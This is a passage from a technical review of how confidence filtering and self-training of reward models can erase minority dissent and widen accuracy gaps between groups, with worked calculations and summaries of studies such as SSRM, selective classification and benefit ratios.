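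These labels are MAR if the dataset records who was a doctor, and MNAR if it does not. In the first case, weighting the doctors' labels by 1/0.4 and the others by 1/0.8 brings support back to 60%. The classification thus depends partly on how much the dataset records, and preference datasets record little. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available ones typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label, and often lack logs of which rater was given which task.

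Recording the annotator's perspective is not always enough either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on labels from two simulated groups, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and gave the models each label's group as an input. When each group judged only its own type of prompt, the models predicted its judgments on the other type with just under 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the groups judged more of each other's prompts, so the problem was again too little overlap.

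Feedback from ordinary use is an even clearer case of MNAR. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study reward models trained on actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they liked it and were in a situation where people copy things. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Dislikes are never recorded, so whether a preference is recorded depends on the preference itself. Their correction estimates the probability of liking and the probability of acting separately, and it removes the bias if those estimates are right. They tested it on simulated copying because their datasets contained explicit ratings.

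A confidence filter can amplify biases of this kind, though it does not create them. Suppose people split 70–30 on a pair, and half of the minority skips it. The recorded labels then split 70 to 15, which puts the majority's share at 82%. If a model learns this figure, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 will keep similar pairs that it would have dropped at the true figure of 70%.

### A pseudo-label is a guess at the majority answer

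The argument that data dropped by a confidence filter are missing at random (MAR) addresses which pairs are dropped, but not how the remaining pairs get their labels. The remaining cases have real labels in Rubin's setting, but in self-training no pair in the unlabeled pool has a human label, including the pairs that pass the filter. The filter only determines which pairs get a guessed label.

The model's guess is the answer it expects most people to prefer. Even a perfect model would label a pair "A" if 85% of people chose A, and that label would not reflect the other 15%. Dropping a disputed pair gives the model no new information about the dispute, while recording it as settled adds false information. Three small calculations separate these effects. They assume that the model is calibrated to human agreement, meaning that its confidence equals the share of people who choose the more popular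 answer. They don't test whether real reward models come close to this.

In an example with 1,000 pairs, 95% of people agree on 700 of them and only 55% agree on the other 300. Mean agreement is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83. A filter at 0.8 keeps only the 700, where agreement is 0.95. Because each pseudo-label names a single winner, agreement appears as 1.00 in the training data. Dropping pairs causes 0.12 of the total error of 0.17, and hard labels cause the other 0.05. Labels that recorded the probability would remove only the error from hard labels. Accepting every pseudo-label would be worse still, because the 300 near-ties would also count as unanimous.

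At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the filter drops a pair with 30% dissent, which has a confidence of 0.70, and keeps one with 15% dissent, at 0.85. If the human labels include 100 judgments on pairs of each kind, and the pool contains 900 more pairs of each kind, the split for the first kind stays at 70–30. For the second kind, the filter adds 900 labels that match the majority, so the split goes from 85–15 to 985–15 and dissent falls from 15% to 1.5%.

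So the milder dispute suffers the greater distortion. A test that counts only dropped disputes would miss this entirely.

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) calculates how much hard (yes-or-no) labels distort an estimate in a simpler setting. An analyst wants to know how much an outcome differs between two groups, but has group membership for only a few people and calibrated probabilities for everyone else. Replacing the probabilities with hard labels multiplies the estimated difference by a factor κ. This factor is the covariance of the hard label with the probability, divided by the variance of the hard label, after removing what the control variables explain. In a simulation with a true difference of 1, hard labels with a cutoff at 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.25, while the probabilities gave 1.00.

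Leaving out the uncertain people, as a confidence filter does, gave a mean squared error 1.6 times that of the estimate from probabilities when the threshold was 0.75. At 0.95, only 57 of 3,000 people remained on average, and the error was 456 times that estimate's error.

Hard labels can also do little harm. In census data on income and education, they recovered about 92% of the difference and had a smaller error than the probabilities, although with 2,000 labeled people a plain regression on those people did better than both. Kurbucz attributes the small loss to a classifier that had rich information and was usually right. Richer information about the text would not settle a 55–45 split over a refusal, though knowing who is judging might help. Kurbucz's results also concern a regression coefficient, which hard labels usually shrink, whereas in a reward model they exaggerate agreement.

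**Dilution.** The third calculation uses the dataset sizes from the Gemma experiment by He and colleagues, with an invented share of contested pairs. It assumes that 30% of the 175,000 human-labeled pairs, or 52,500, are contested and that every pair that passes the filter is settled. Adding the first round's 135,000 pseudo-labels lowers the contested share to 52,500 of 310,000, or 16.9%. With the second round's 231,000 pseudo-labels instead, the share is 52,500 of 406,000, or 12.9%.

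All 52,500 pairs are still in the training data. If the developer can identify them, it could restore their share to 30% in the second round by counting each one about 2.9 times.

The shares may also overstate the loss of influence, because confident pairs change the scores less than near-ties do. Once the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the additions and 0.5 to the near-ties, 231,000 additions affect the scores about as much as 23,000 near-ties. But SSRM starts training afresh in every round, and all pairs have roughly equal influence until the scores spread out.

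### When the bias is harmless

A model can be right about cases it has never seen. Suppose people judge answers by helpfulness and caution, and one step in either adds 1.5 points to an answer's score. If answer A is a step ahead of answer B on both, it scores 3.0 points higher and 95% of people choose it. If A is a step ahead on helpfulness but a step behind on caution, the scores are equal and people split evenly. A filter with a 0.8 confidence threshold keeps the first kind of pair and drops the second.

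A model can learn from the kept pairs that the two weights add up to 3.0, but not that they are equal. Weights of 3.0 for helpfulness and 0 for caution fit just as well, and a model with those weights would give the helpful answer a 95% chance of being preferred in a pair where people are evenly divided. The model extrapolates wrongly despite having the right form, because no kept pair sets one quality against the other. If the data also include pairs in which one answer is two steps more helpful and equally cautious, those pairs pass the filter because their gap is also 3.0, and they fix the weight of helpfulness at 1.5. The model then predicts the even split correctly without having trained on evenly divided pairs.

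Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the general condition latent positivity. The training data must contain every combination of the underlying qualities that affect people's choices, though not every possible text. In one experiment, they computed preferences from two qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following, with weights of one quarter and three quarters. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on answers where the qualities tended to conflict. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated qualities and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs similar to the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would barely have noticed the problem.

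The researchers did not filter by confidence, and they used a formula to set every preference, so the experiment provides no evidence about disputes between people. It does show the harm of training mostly on cases where good qualities coincide. A confidence filter tends to select such cases, and ordinary data may already contain many of them. In the full dataset behind the experiment, the correlation between the qualities was 0.63.

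Correct extrapolation also requires correct labels on the kept pairs. Hard pseudo-labels record 100% agreement, which the model can approach only by widening the gap between the two responses' scores, so training on them inflates the weights. An exact tie stays a tie because its gap is zero, but a mild preference becomes exaggerated. With weights of 1.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for caution, a pair that sets one against the other has a gap of 0.5 and a predicted split of 62–38. If self-training doubles both weights, the gap grows to 1.0 and the model predicts 73–27.

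The sky photographs are an encouraging example. With human labels on 40% of the images, pseudo-labeling raised the F1 score for mixed cloud, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.38 to 0.47. The filter favored other categories, but the human labels still included mixed scenes. Part of the gain may come from the additional training, because Bou Dagher and colleagues found almost no difference on overall measures between pseudo-labeling and the same amount of extra training on human labels alone. Assigning the human labels to the images with the lowest confidence raised the score to 0.51. Each photograph has one correct category, so these results concern hard cases rather than contested ones.

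Some uses do not require correct extrapolation. A reward model that only ranks solutions to arithmetic problems will rarely encounter a conflict of values, and how it judges pet discipline does not matter. Hard labels are also good enough if the only goal is to pick the answer that most people prefer, because a pair recorded as 100–0 has the same winner as one recorded as 85–15. Neither exception applies to a general chatbot. Its users choose the topics, and if its reward model exaggerates agreement, training will push it toward the majority's answer more strongly than the actual split of opinion supports.

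## Does abstaining when unsure treat all groups of cases alike?

A confidence filter can raise the average accuracy of the labels it keeps while lowering it for some groups of cases. Most of the evidence comes from studies of models that may decline to answer, tested on photographs, X-rays and online comments. The results apply fairly directly to preference pairs if the groups are topics or languages. If the groups are people who disagree, a further problem is that a dissenter's choice counts as an error however good the model is.

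### A filter is a model that may abstain

In selective classification, a model makes a prediction ŷ for an input x, together with a confidence c(x), and abstains if the confidence is below a threshold τ. Two numbers describe how well this works:

coverage = P(c(x) ≥ τ)

selective accuracy = P(ŷ = y | c(x) ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that match the label y. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy.

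A confidence filter is a selective classifier whose accepted predictions become training labels. In the first round of SSRM, for example, Llama's coverage, the share of predictions accepted, was 8%. When a model abstains on an X-ray, a doctor reads it, but when a filter drops a preference pair, usually nobody looks at it. The next model then trains on the pairs that passed, including any that were mislabeled.

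### Where abstaining makes a group worse off

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classifiers on five datasets with misleading cues. In one, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model trained to recognize hair color partly learns to recognize gender. It does badly on blond men, who make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The researchers grouped the examples in each dataset by true label and cue, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the confidence threshold rose.

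| Dataset | Question | Misleading cue | Typical worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the hair blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Water birds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
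| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Words like "never" | Neutral pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the model's more confident predictions for the worst group were more often wrong. Even on MultiNLI, where every group gained, the gap between groups widened. When the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. A different measure of confidence, based on how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave similar results.

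The CheXpert case shows why the average can mislead. The model does worst on patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube. Doctors often treat this fluid with a tube, so patients without one may still be undiagnosed, and they are the patients for whom the model would be most useful.

### The margin calculation

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity called the margin. It equals the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For a choice between two labels, they define confidence as

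c = ½ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the predicted label. Under Bradley–Terry this is half the gap between the two scores. A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, a probability of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

At threshold τ, the model is right about cases with a margin of at least τ, wrong about those at −τ or below, and abstains on everything between. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and a variance of 1, its selective accuracy is

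A(τ) = Φ(μ − τ) / [Φ(μ − τ) + Φ(−μ − τ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The denominator is the group's coverage.

A group with a mean margin of 1 has positive margins in 84% of cases, so its accuracy without a threshold is 84%. A threshold of 1 keeps the 50% of cases with margins above 1 and the 2.3% with margins below −1. Coverage is then 52.3%, and accuracy rises to 50 / 52.3, or 96%. In a group with a mean margin of −0.2, the same threshold keeps the 11.5% of cases above 1 and the 21.2% below −1. It removes 73% of the right answers but only 63% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 42% to 35%.

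| Mean margin | Accuracy at τ = 0 | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

The groups with means of 0.2 and −0.2 have the same coverage, so counting dropped cases would not show that filtering helps one and harms the other.

A developer who checks only average accuracy will miss the damage if the weak group is small. Suppose a pool contains 900 pairs from the group with mean 1 and 100 from the group with mean −0.2. Labeling every pair gives 80% accuracy. A threshold of 1 keeps 503 pairs, and 92% of their labels are right. Only 33 of the kept pairs belong to the weak group, but they account for about half of the wrong labels, up from 29% before filtering.

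Jones and colleagues prove that this result holds for any symmetric margin distribution, not just normal ones, that is "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. These include equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same variance. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the group starts at 50% or above, and never raises it if the group starts below 50%. Skewing the distribution to the right preserves a rising accuracy curve, and skewing it to the left preserves a falling one. The theorem does not cover the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, which start above 50% but have left-skewed margins. Their accuracy first rose and then fell.

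A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, the researchers imagined a filter that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. If the weak group in the pool of 1,000 pairs is replaced with the one whose mean is 0.2, the real threshold raises that group's accuracy to 65%, while the imaginary filter would raise it to 82%. When the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only in their mean, the real filter never gives the weaker group higher accuracy than the imaginary one does, at any threshold. The imaginary filter is useful only for comparison, since nobody could build it without already knowing every label.

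### When every group gains

The calculation suggests closing the gap in accuracy before applying a threshold. Jones and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is currently highest. The trained models had similar accuracy across groups, and abstaining then helped the worst group on all five datasets, at roughly the rate of the group-blind yardstick, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. However, group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and few preference datasets include such labels.

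In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) start from calibration instead of accuracy. If a confidence of 0.7 means 70% correct in every group, and likewise at every other level, raising the confidence threshold can't lower any group's accuracy. It removes each group's least accurate cases first, so the average accuracy of the rest goes up.

To do this, they trained models toward a condition called sufficiency, in which group membership adds no information about the label once the model's internal features are known. On CivilComments, this reduced the area between the two groups' precision curves, a measure of disparity across all levels of coverage, from 0.026 to 0.010. On CheXpert, the area fell from 0.064 to 0.031, whereas group DRO raised it to 0.080. On census data about income, equal treatment lowered average accuracy somewhat. *Selective Regression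 Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar theorem for models that predict numbers. If the same condition holds, every subgroup's mean squared error falls as coverage falls.

These guarantees are consistent with the result for blond men. A model can be calibrated for men as a whole and still fail on blond men, because that group is defined by its true label. Suppose 10% of the men in a set of photographs are blond, and a model that can't make out their hair color gives each man a 10% chance of being blond. The model is perfectly calibrated for men, and it predicts "not blond" for each of them with a confidence of 0.9. It is right about nine men in ten but wrong about every blond man. Bu and colleagues point out that the widening gaps Jones and colleagues found are gaps in recall, the share of each true class that the model recognizes.

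Dissenters in preference data are in the same position as the blond men. The majority's answer is wrong for every dissenter, and raising the confidence threshold only selects pairs where dissenters are rarer.

### Topics and languages

A case's topic can be identified from its text, so a reward model can in principle learn how much people agree about each topic and be calibrated on each one separately. Tests of language models suggest that this doesn't happen automatically.

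Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on comments from CivilComments and grouped the test comments by the identity they mention. When the model answered only the 70% of cases it was most confident about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Without abstention, the error rate was 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity, and with abstention it was still 11 points higher. For comments that mention women or men, the gap practically disappeared.

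Whether this replicates the 2020 result depends on the measure. The gap for comments about white people shrank in percentage points, but it fell by only 43% while overall error fell by 86%, so the remaining errors were far more concentrated in that group. Abstaining could not remove them because the model was confident. For example, it gave the harmless sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91% probability of being toxic. The groups here also mix toxic and harmless comments, unlike those of Jones and colleagues, which may be why the error rate did not rise in any of the four groups with published figures.

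Surana also reports an exception to the remedy, in which abstaining raised the overall error rate after training with group DRO. In this case, the training had failed to equalize accuracy. The gap for comments about white people was 20.5 points with group DRO and 19.9 without it. The theory concerns models that already have similar margins across groups, and group DRO evidently doesn't always produce such models, so this result isn't quite a counterexample.

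Languages can differ even more than topics. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven language models the same school and university questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time. In the African languages, the figure was 60%, and chance would be 50%. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating the probabilities doesn't help if it leaves their order unchanged, because the same answers remain at the top.

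Some of this gap may come from difficulty rather than language. When Grimbly restricted the English questions to the hardest ones, until English accuracy was as low as accuracy in the African languages, the models' confidence ranked the English answers almost as badly. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions of equal English difficulty, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Similarly, if a filter dropped more pairs about religion than about cooking, the religious pairs might be contested, or the model might just know less about religion.

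Rare groups probably lose the most coverage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes predictive uncertainty as concentrated in under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. A separate threshold for each group can equalize error rates, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a group with a high error rate then gets fewer answers. In the margin example, holding the group with mean 0.2 to the 96% accuracy of the stronger group would require a threshold above 7, and fewer than one case in a trillion would pass. Requiring equal accuracy on a contested topic could therefore leave almost no training pairs for that topic.

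### Communities that read the same text

A reward model that sees only the text makes the same prediction for a pair of responses whichever community is judging it. If the communities would choose differently, knowing the judge's community adds information about the label beyond the prediction, so the sufficiency condition fails whatever the model learns from the text.

A perfectly calibrated model can reproduce the pattern in CelebA. Suppose a fifth of the judges belong to a smaller community. Half of the pairs concern writing style, and 65% of each community prefers the same answer. The other half concern refusals, which 95% of the larger community and 25% of the smaller one prefer. Overall support for refusing is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. The model's confidence is therefore 0.65 for style and 0.81 for refusals, and a filter at 0.8 keeps only the refusal pairs.

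| | Agreement with all pseudo-labels | Agreement with kept pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73% | 81% |
| Larger community | 80% | 95% |
| Smaller community | 45% | 25% |

The filter removes the pairs on which the communities were equally divided and keeps those on which one outvotes the other. This happens here even though there is no misleading cue and the model has not misjudged overall opinion.

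Real communities may not differ this much. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared about 75,000 labels from three language models with human annotators' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the favored group varied by dataset. Disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement with them much better than gender, race or education did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern in this kind of labeling.

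That is good evidence against a general bias toward one demographic group, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. The study put all non-white annotators into one category and averaged over every text in a dataset, so it could have missed dissent that appears only on certain texts, such as insults aimed at the dissenters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model for this situation, where the people a statement targets may be a small fraction of the annotators. They found that people's demographics and their opinions about online content help predict their individual ratings. Some communities form around values rather than race or education, and a demographic survey would miss them.

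### Degrees of dispute

Grouping cases by how much people disagree shows a problem with the term "accuracy", which here means agreement with the majority label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of social media posts that three annotators each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones. Training on the annotators' split votes made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers interpret the lower accuracy on disputed posts as a failure that better training cannot fix.

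Part of the drop, however, comes from noise in the labels. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, then among sets of three annotators who split two to one, the majority label is "hateful" 60% of the time. A model that always chose the more common opinion would match the recorded majority on only 60% of these split votes. Without many more annotators per post, nobody can tell how much of the 58% reflects the model's weakness and how much reflects noise in the labels.

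The annotators apparently disagreed mostly because they judged the severity of the same content differently, not because they were careless. They had also highlighted the words that led to their choices. Among pairs who disagreed over whether to choose "hateful" or "offensive", 58% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some had highlighted identical words.

Jones and colleagues found that their group DRO model improved unusually slowly on two groups in CivilComments, and they suggested that label noise might be the cause. When they removed comments that between 50% and 60% of annotators had called toxic, the results fit the general pattern. A narrow vote on toxicity can be noise, but it can also reflect a contested case. If the removed comments were contested, the results fit the pattern because the model was tested only where people agree.

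A filter removes disputed cases only if the model is unsure about them. In HateXplain, when annotators disagreed over whether a post was "hateful" or "offensive", the model trained on majority labels averaged 0.71 confidence in its wrong answers, and the model trained on split votes averaged 0.65. Many of these errors would fall below a threshold of 0.8, but the averages don't show how many would pass, and the study did not test abstention.

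Moral questions give more reason to doubt that confidence filtering removes disputed cases. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behavior, and asked ten language models to judge each one repeatedly. The models matched people well where nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people are evenly split, a difference of that size means 84% of the model's verdicts go the same way. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models deciding who should receive scarce resources also look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

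These were chatbots giving repeated answers, not reward models comparing two responses. But if a reward model behaved the same way, a filter with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep a dilemma that divides people evenly and label it with one side's verdict.

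## Does self-training widen the gap between easy and difficult cases?

Self-training often helps a model most with the cases it already handles well, and in some experiments it lowers performance on the weakest groups. One exception is an SSRM reward model that gained 18 points in the category where it started lowest. Nearly all the evidence concerns cases with a right answer, so it applies more directly to hard cases than to contested ones.

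### How a head start grows

Each round's pseudo-labels train the next model, so an early difference in accuracy between topics can grow. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 85% of pairs about cooking and 60% of pairs about tax law, and the unlabeled pool holds 1,000 pairs on each topic. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, perhaps 600 cooking pairs pass, 570 of them labeled correctly, but only 150 tax pairs pass, 105 of them labeled correctly. The next model then trains on 19 correct labels for every wrong one on cooking, but only slightly more than two for every wrong one on tax law. It improves more on cooking, so even more cooking pairs pass in the next round.

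Two things slow the widening of the gap. A topic at 95% accuracy has little room to improve. Also, the same parameters score every answer, so a habit the model learns from cooking pairs, such as checking whether an answer addresses the question, can carry over to tax law.

### A bound on the error

The loop's effect on different groups is the subject of a proof by Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*. They study a simplified version with two models. The first trains on the labeled examples and labels all the others. The second trains on everything. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the second model's error rate is at most

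η′ · N_U / N + P(Ỹ ≠ Ỹ*) + √(2 log(4/δ) / N).

Here η′ is the first model's error rate, N_U is the number of unlabeled examples and N is the total number of examples. Ỹ is an example's pseudo-label, treated as a random draw from the probabilities it records, and Ỹ* is its most probable value.

The first term in the bound is the share of wrong labels in the combined data. If 90% of the examples are unlabeled, a 10% error rate on one group adds 9 percentage points to that group's bound, and a 40% error rate on another adds 36. The second term measures how undecided the pseudo-labels are and is zero for hard labels. The third shrinks as the number of independent examples grows. Zhu and colleagues identify the first term as the main source of unequal results.

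An upper bound on a group's error rate can't by itself show that the model does badly on that group, because the true rate may be far lower. But the proof also gives a lower bound on the damage from wrong labels, and the two bounds nearly meet if the second model reproduces its training labels almost perfectly. The researchers call their two-model setting a worst case because real methods keep relabeling the data as the model improves.

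Reading the first term as "wrong labels" assumes that every example has one true class. Suppose people split 60–40 on a preference pair. A hard label for the majority's answer adds 0.4 to the first term and nothing to the second, while a soft label that records the split adds nothing to the first and 0.4 to the second. The total is the same, so this bound can't be used to tell a training set that preserves the dispute from one that erases it.

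### The benefit ratio

To measure who gains, Zhu and colleagues compare three models: one trained on the labeled examples only, one after self-training, and one trained with true labels for everything. A group's benefit ratio is

(accuracy after self-training − accuracy with few labels) / (accuracy with all labels − accuracy with few labels).

A ratio of 1 means self-training helped the group as much as human labels would have. A negative ratio means self-training hurt the group. The calculation requires the true labels, so it works only on datasets where researchers have hidden them from the model.

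The error bounds predict roughly when the ratio turns negative. The predicted value is 1 − η/Δ, where η is the share of wrong labels in the group's data and

Δ = √(2 log(4/δ) / n_L) − √(2 log(4/δ) / n),

with n_L labeled examples out of n for the group. For 100 labeled examples out of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.27. Wrong labels on 10% of the data then give a ratio of 0.62, and wrong labels on 30% give −0.13. In the second group, the harm from bad labels outweighs the advantage of having more data.

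A confidence filter usually lowers η by dropping doubtful labels, but it also lowers n, especially for groups on which the model is unsure. The margin calculation by Jones and colleagues suggests that filtering may even raise η for a group on which the model is right less than half the time.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of a hard confidence threshold. They test MixMatch, UDA and MixText, a method for text. MixMatch keeps every image, averages a model's predictions for several altered copies of it, and sharpens the average toward one class. UDA trains a model to make the same prediction for an example and an altered copy, and Zhu and colleagues analyze it without a threshold.

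On small photographs in ten classes and on questions from Yahoo! Answers, classes with higher initial accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, and some of the weakest classes had ratios near zero. In a harder test, the researchers trained models to recognize 20 broad categories of objects and measured accuracy on the 100 narrower categories within them. Some of the narrower categories had negative ratios. When the researchers used only 150 labels for the ten photograph classes and gave half the classes twice as many labels as the other half, two classes lost accuracy with MixMatch and four with UDA. However, some weak classes improved, and losses were less common with more labels and balanced data.

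The comments in the Jigsaw toxicity dataset are closer to preference data. Zhu and colleagues divided them into eight groups by the race mentioned (Asian, Black, Latin or white) and whether the comment was toxic.

| Training data | Range of benefit ratios | Negative ratios | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, 400 labels | −13.8% to 29.5% | 3 of 8 | 12.5% | 19.28 |
| Labeled part balanced | −11.3% to 33.9% | 2 of 8 | 13.1% | 17.29 |
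| Labeled and unlabeled parts balanced | −7.4% to 40.6% | 1 of 8 | 13.7% | 15.29 |
| Both balanced, more labels | 3.9% to 25.0% | 0 of 8 | 15.1% | 7.64 |

The main text gives 800 labels for the last row, but the appendix lists the same 7.64 under 1,200 labels and gives 11.69 for 800, so the correct count is unclear. Either way, the spread shrinks as the data become more balanced and labels more plentiful. Even the best self-training setting brought only 15% of the gain from full labeling.

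The ratios for individual groups changed erratically. For non-toxic comments that mention white people, the ratio was 29.5%, 3.7%, −7.4% and 20.0% from the top row to the bottom. The smallest group had only 282 comments before balancing, so the downward trend in the spread is more believable than any single ratio.

Balancing would be hard to apply to preference data. The groups depend partly on the true label, so a developer would have to know which unlabeled comments are toxic to balance them, and Zhu and colleagues admit that this is impractical. With preference data, the developer would similarly have to know which unlabeled pairs are contested.

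### SSRM by category

SSRM does use a hard threshold, and its results include scores by category for models trained with few labels, with self-training and with all labels. He and colleagues do not report benefit ratios, but simple arithmetic on their published scores gives them. For Llama on Chat Hard, the category of harder chat questions, the ratio is

(59.21 − 40.79) / (65.35 − 40.79) = 18.42 / 24.56 = 0.75.

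| Model | Category | Few labels | After round 3 | All labels | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Chat | 96.09 | 98.32 | 98.60 | 0.89 |
| | Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 | 0.75 |
| | Safety | 62.37 | 85.68 | 88.81 | 0.88 |
| | Reasoning | 76.11 | 93.57 | 92.07 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2B | Chat | 90.78 | 94.41 | 94.97 | 0.87 |
| | Chat Hard | 35.96 | 35.65 | 37.50 | −0.20 |
| | Safety | 31.38 | 53.79 | 61.76 | 0.74 |
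| | Reasoning | 51.61 | 66.33 | 68.81 | 0.86 |

Chat Hard has the lowest ratio for both models, as we would expect from the feedback loop. But the ratios are fragile. Gemma's −0.20 is a fall of 0.31 points divided by a possible gain of only 1.54. One round earlier, its Chat Hard score was 37.06, which gives a ratio of 0.71. Llama's order changes completely between rounds. After round 2, Chat Hard had the highest ratio of the four categories (0.95) and Chat the lowest (0.22). The paper reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

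A low starting score did not reliably lead to a small gain. Gemma began with 31% on Safety, below its score on Chat Hard and well below random guessing, and still gained 22 points. PairRM has no benefit ratios because the researchers never trained it with all the labels. Safety was its weakest category at the start, but its Safety score rose from 39.80 to 88.91, while its Chat Hard score fell from 53.29 to 42.98.

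The accuracy gap between Chat and Chat Hard is steadier than the ratios because it does not involve dividing by a small number. It shrank from 55 points to 39 for Llama, but grew from 55 to 59 for Gemma and from 37 to 49 for PairRM. With all the true labels, Gemma's gap would have been 57, so most of its widening did not come from using pseudo-labels.

He and colleagues attribute Gemma's poor performance on Chat Hard to length. The Chat category favors long answers and Chat Hard favors simple ones, so a small model that learns to prefer length improves on Chat but gets worse on Chat Hard. Gemma scored 50% on Chat Hard before any preference training, and training on human labels alone lowered that to 36%. The larger Llama model handled the conflict better. On this explanation, the problem is a misleading cue, like gender in recognizing blond men, more than difficulty itself.

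Every Chat Hard prompt has one accepted answer, so the category can show whether self-training helps with hard cases, but not whether it preserves disagreement about contested ones.

Self-training also made Gemma more confident and better calibrated. Gemma was underconfident at first, especially for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, its probabilities matched the recorded labels more closely across the whole range, so the rise in confidence was largely justified. This counts against the idea that self-training only makes a model more confident in its mistakes. But the calibration curve pools the whole dataset, so slight underconfidence on some other pairs could hide overconfidence on contested ones.

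### Language models that train on their own majority answers

Much larger gaps appear in research on language models that solve math and science problems. In a common method, the model answers a problem many times, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards answers that match it. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a version of this method for unlabeled test questions and found that improvement tends to decrease as questions get harder.

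These experiments train the model that writes the answers, not a reward model, and the basic method keeps every vote however narrow it is. They are still a useful test of the loop because every problem has a known answer that researchers can withhold from training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for a small math model, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

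| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 95.0% | 69.1 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 55.0 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 48.7 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 37.2 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 47.0% | 24.7 |

The gap between the easiest and hardest levels grew from under 4 points to 48. However, the model started out solving a quarter of the easiest problems and almost as many of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was probably limiting its scores, such as giving answers in the wrong format. If so, part of the new gap already existed in the model's ability, and training only made it visible. The comparison also lacks a model trained with the right answers, which might have shown a wide gap too.

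The same pattern appears across subjects. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), majority-vote training produced large gains only where the model already suited the task. One model gained 21.3 points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 points on a set of logic problems.

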